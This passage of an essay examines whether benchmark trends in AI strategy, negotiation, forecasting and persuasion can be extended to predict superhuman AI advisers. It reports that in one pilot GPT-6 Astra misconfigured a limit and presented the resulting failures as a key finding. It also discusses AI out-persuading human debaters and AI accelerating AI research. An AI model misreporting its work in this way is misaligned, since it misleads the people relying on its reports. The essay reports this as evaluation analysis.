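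Both models date from 2025, so the contrast with Claude Opus 4.7 might reflect a year of progress, or it might reflect the difference between the tasks. A negotiator who knows the other side's exact price limit only has to make an offer just inside it, whereas a list of priorities across ten terms is useful only to a negotiator who can plan a series of exchanges. Running the car negotiation on current frontier models would show which explanation is right.

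### Which explanation fits the results

The strongest evidence that models improved by making fewer mistakes comes from tests of arithmetic and staying within limits. Accuracy jumped from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in PieArena, and money-losing deals disappeared among the flagship models in Liang and Xu's supply contracts. In chess, among models that answer with little reasoning, most of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also came from fewer illegal moves.

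The best evidence of better judgement comes from tests in which compliance was already close to perfect. In GENSTRAT, where every model picked from a menu of legal moves, GPT-6 Astra made far fewer mistakes in the solved games than the weakest models did. In *LLM Chess*, neither GPT-4o nor o3 lost a game against the random player by failing to follow instructions, but only o3 could reliably win. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in TERMS-Bench is similar evidence. Menus make it easier to compare models' judgement, but they also mean that models don't have to work out the legal moves themselves, so these results overstate how well a model would do without a menu.

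The two sets of results mostly concern different stages. When v was low, as it was for most chat models in chess and for GPT-3.5 in bargaining, models could gain a lot from better compliance. Once v reaches 0.99, perfect compliance can add at most 0.01 × (q − f), which is 0.006 in the example above. The frontier models of 2026 are at about that point on short, well-specified tasks, so any further large gain there has to come from better choices or better adaptation. The invalid orders in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games suggest that models may still gain from better compliance on long or unfamiliar tasks.

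Adaptation has the weakest record of the four. Models do well when told an opponent's strategy or price limit, but there is little evidence that successive generations have become much better at working it out during play.

### Whether following rules is part of the skill

When a model acts alone, the split between better judgement and fewer mistakes is artificial, because avoiding basic mistakes is part of being good at strategy or negotiation. A model that forfeits a game loses it whatever the reason, and an agent that buys and sells for its user without review needs to stay within the budget as much as it needs to bargain well.

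When a model only advises, a client reads the advice before acting on it. The client would notice an illegal chess move or a price below cost and ask again, which raises f in the formula. If the client catches every invalid proposal and the model then produces a valid one of its usual quality, the score equals q. The gain in the example shrinks from 0.294 to 0.10, and all of the remaining gain comes from better judgement.

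Few clients would notice that a model had misread two cards in a poker hand or miscalculated the value of a contract with seven terms, but a spreadsheet or a rule-checking program can easily find such errors. No comparable check exists for a poor plan, which may look sensible until it fails. In Anthropic's office market, the stronger model got better prices than the weaker one for the same goods, yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

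## Can the trend be extended to superhuman advisers?

Newer models mostly play and bargain better than older ones, so a forecaster might draw a line through their scores and read off the year when AI advisers overtake the best human strategists. The argument needs four premises:

1. The scores measure one skill, on a scale where a point means the same at every level.
2. The rate of gain will last.
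3. The scale has a mark for the best human strategists, and the line will pass it.
4. A model that plays better than people also advises better than they do.

Moderate doubts about each premise leave a lot of doubt about the conclusion. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be 41% (0.8⁴).

### One skill, many scales

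The best evidence for a single underlying skill comes from GENSTRAT, where models' rankings in the betting games were similar to their rankings in six other kinds of game, even after Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for general ability. Individual models can still differ greatly from this pattern, so a forecast for models in general is more reliable than one for a particular release. GPT-5.5 was far worse than GPT-5.4 at chess but about as good at poker, and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked much higher in PieArena's negotiations over several terms than in those over price alone.

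A stable scale is harder to defend because two reasonable measures of the same work can give very different slopes. *TasteVal* tests how well models design AI research experiments, which a fixed coding agent runs. It uses two measures. The first is efficiency, so if the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The second is the quality of the model's final result compared with the expert's.

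| | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since then | Growth in a year at the latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 14.0 months | 3.0 months | 16-fold |
| Quality of the final result | 14.6 months | 14.6 months | 1.8-fold |

Both rows come from the same runs. Models now reach a good answer much sooner (first row), which matters to a client who needs a plan within the hour. Their final answers are improving at the old pace (second row), and this is the trend that matters to a client who can wait a month.

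Broad indices of ability have a similar problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. As with IQ, the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the top overall score with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but that Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

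### How much a slope depends on its starting point

The estimated rate of gain in chess ratings can change a lot depending on which model is the starting point. The table uses straight lines from each of five OpenAI models to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026 and is rated 1996. All the models used a high thinking budget except o3, which has only one setting. The last column extends each line to grandmaster level, about 737 points above Astra. This assumes that one point on the list equals one FIDE point, which is only roughly right.

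| Starting model | Released | Rating | Points gained per month up to Astra | Months from Astra to grandmaster level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1334 | 39 | 19 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 1430 | 57 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 1148 | 141 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 378 | 324 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 1587 | 205 | 4 |

All five lines end at the same model, but extending them gives dates for OpenAI's first grandmaster that range from November 2026 to the spring of 2028. The steepest line starts from GPT-5.5's unusually poor result, so most of its slope reflects a recovery from that result. Using GPT-5.5's rating at its extra-high thinking budget would lower the 324 figure to 299. In April 2026, a forecaster who compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.5 would have predicted a loss of 210 points a month.

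Luck in individual games affects the slope less than the choice of starting point does. Given the uncertainty in the two ratings, the slope from GPT-5.1 is between about 38 and 75 points a month, a much narrower range than the one in the table. The slope also depends on the developer, as Google's best rating rose by only 7 points a month from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Whether the general pace will last

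A forecaster could avoid this noise by extending a broad index of capability instead and assuming that strategic skill will keep up with it. Tests by Zhu, Sun and colleagues give that assumption some support, because negotiation scores had a correlation of 0.93 with exam scores. General progress has also continued through several changes of method, and on most measures it has sped up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is mostly about the first speed-up, which came with reasoning models and appears in three of its four measures. The exception is an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests progress on it may have stayed steady because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. The same could be true of strategy. Developers could focus reinforcement learning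 on games and simple bargaining, where a program can score the result, but this would be harder for advice.

A second speed-up is more controversial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thinks AI's own work on AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

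If METR is right, a straight-line extrapolation could underestimate future progress, because better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research earlier than he had expected, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before, as it would be if it had sped up twice. On this reading, each company has sped up once, and neither speed-up is a reason to expect another.

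The shape of the Anthropic trend also depends on which models a chart includes. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph several ways and finds that a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits quite well.

### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, also shows a sign of acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss, a measure of prediction error, that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for each next word) fell by 2% a year before the change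 and by 14% a year after it.

The break may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. Progress would look very fast during such a catch-up and slow down afterwards.

It is also unclear how much the fall in loss has improved what models can do. Two broad capability indices show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which a text-prediction test doesn't capture. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This matters a great deal for strategy, because much of GPT-5's score in cooperative bargaining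 games came from reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. Lower loss on OpenAI's code suggests that future models will start from a stronger base, but it doesn't show when their strategic advice will improve.

### Ceilings and missing human marks

A careful ten-year-old can draw every game of noughts and crosses against a perfect player, so no machine can be superhuman at it. In harder solved games, scores are also limited by perfect play. Suppose three generations of a model average −0.8, −0.4 and 0 chips per deal against equilibrium play. A straight line through those scores would put the fourth generation at +0.4, but no player can expect to do better than break even. GPT-6 Astra already had zero regret on 99.1% of its decisions in GENSTRAT's solved games, so its successors can raise that share by at most 0.9 percentage points.

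Models can quickly approach a test's maximum score. The best models took only six months to pass a 90% win rate at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Further gains at that difficulty can total at most 10 points, so scores that level off near the maximum are not evidence that progress has stopped.

Relative ratings can rise without limit, but they don't include a human reference point. Under PieArena's formula, a model rated 1 point above GPT-5 should take 73% of the surplus when negotiating against it. A forecaster could then use GPT-5's results against students to estimate how the new model would do against students. Those results would be of little help in estimating how it would do against the best human negotiators, who have not taken part.

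The phrase "any human strategist" also needs a definition. In chess, public ratings identify the best human players. Campaign managers, generals and diplomats have no such ratings, and their records depend heavily on luck and on which side they worked for.

### A better-founded extrapolation

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of predictions about real events, is a much better basis for extrapolating a trend, because people and models answer the same kind of questions and are scored on the same scale. Epoch AI notes that models can't have learned the answers in training, since the events haven't happened yet when the models make their forecasts. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, set the human baseline. When the institute launched the benchmark, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model (p < 0.001).

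A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Around April 2026, superforecasters had a score of about 0.039 on questions taken from prediction markets, and the best AI system had 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). The AI's score was about 50% worse. Taking square roots turns the scores into typical errors of 20 and 24 percentage points, a difference of 23%, so even here the size of the gap depends on the scale.

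The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 on questions that the benchmark generates from economic and other data. A system from the company Cassi AI then ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. By July, the overall accuracy of Cassi AI's system did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and neither did that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). The institute thinks AI systems have probably already reached parity. If so, there is no future date of parity to project.

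Others dispute this:

- The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would compare on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays frozen. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, but the institute itself concedes that the estimate grows less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.
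- On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A program that simply copied the price would do about as well as either, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence of equal judgement.
- Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used data from another forecasting site, Metaculus. It extended the trend to July 2026, added nine months' worth of progress for specialised forecasting software, and put the best AI systems at about 31, compared with 36 for the top professionals.
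- *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that researchers have not yet tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or statistical noise.

Unlike the strategy tests, ForecastBench has new questions, a human group scored on the same scale as the models, and real outcomes to check forecasts against. Even so, experts disagree about whether models have overtaken the humans. A forecast that AI will overtake the best human strategists in a particular year deserves much less confidence, because the scale it relies on includes no strategists.

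Accurate forecasts would help an adviser, but a strategist also has to choose an action and allow for how rivals will respond. Forecasters on ForecastBench usually have no influence over the event and no opponent who reacts to their forecasts.

### From good play to good advice

Some evidence from work closer to advising supports rapid progress. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on TasteVal's tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Deciding what to try next and learning from the result is a large part of planning, and models were weak at it in Earthborne Rangers.

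Each TasteVal task, though, has a clear score that a program can calculate quickly, and a strategic adviser almost never has such a score to work with. When Jaffe and Sherburn, who built the test, withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts the model was compared against had kept the scoring method. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no wholly new idea in 540 submissions by models or in the human submissions, so originality may not have been necessary to do well.

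Persuasion is the clearest case of AI beating experts at something political advisers do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, a person rated a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a test where people could donate part of a real £1 bonus to charity, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

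The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had practised against it. Producing more arguments per minute is an advantage in a chat, but much less of one in a strategy paper that a human team has had a month to write. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators or politicians, whom they did not test, might do better than the debaters and canvassers.

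Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work point the other way. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the required points. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because somebody would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such a mistake is dangerous in an adviser because the report still looks competent.

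Newer models did not pass either. In November, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, a 17-point gap that a forecaster relying on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have missed, since the two roughly tie on it. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's score also rose by 17 points in a single release, so models may soon meet the standard.

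METR found a similar split. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks that a program can check but remained weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

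The trend is hard to extend partly because experts disagree about what good judgement is. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals. Although Anthropic selected cases where the raters agreed, other researchers matched the test's answers only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort. Because the answer key is so uncertain, an adviser with better judgement than every expert could lose marks for disagreeing with them.

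Open political strategy is even further from anything researchers have scored. A party leader or president has no fixed list of moves, colleagues disagree about what would count as winning, results can take years to appear, and nobody can rerun an election with a different plan. Developers therefore have few scored examples to train on, and evaluators have no series of scores to extend. Models may still become superhuman at political strategy, since it involves forecasting, persuasion and bargaining, and they are improving at all three. But even a steep rise in game scores can't establish that improving at these skills leads to better political advice. That would take a record of models' advice on real decisions, along with human advisers' advice on comparable ones.

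### Two expert forecasts

Informed people disagree widely about how soon AI will surpass experts in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that runaway AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

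When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's disputed three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems and learn from every failure. Much of AI research offers similar feedback, as do poker and simple bargaining, but political strategy offers very little. Current evidence therefore supports Patel's forecast for AI researchers better than the forecast for every field, which would cover strategic advisers.
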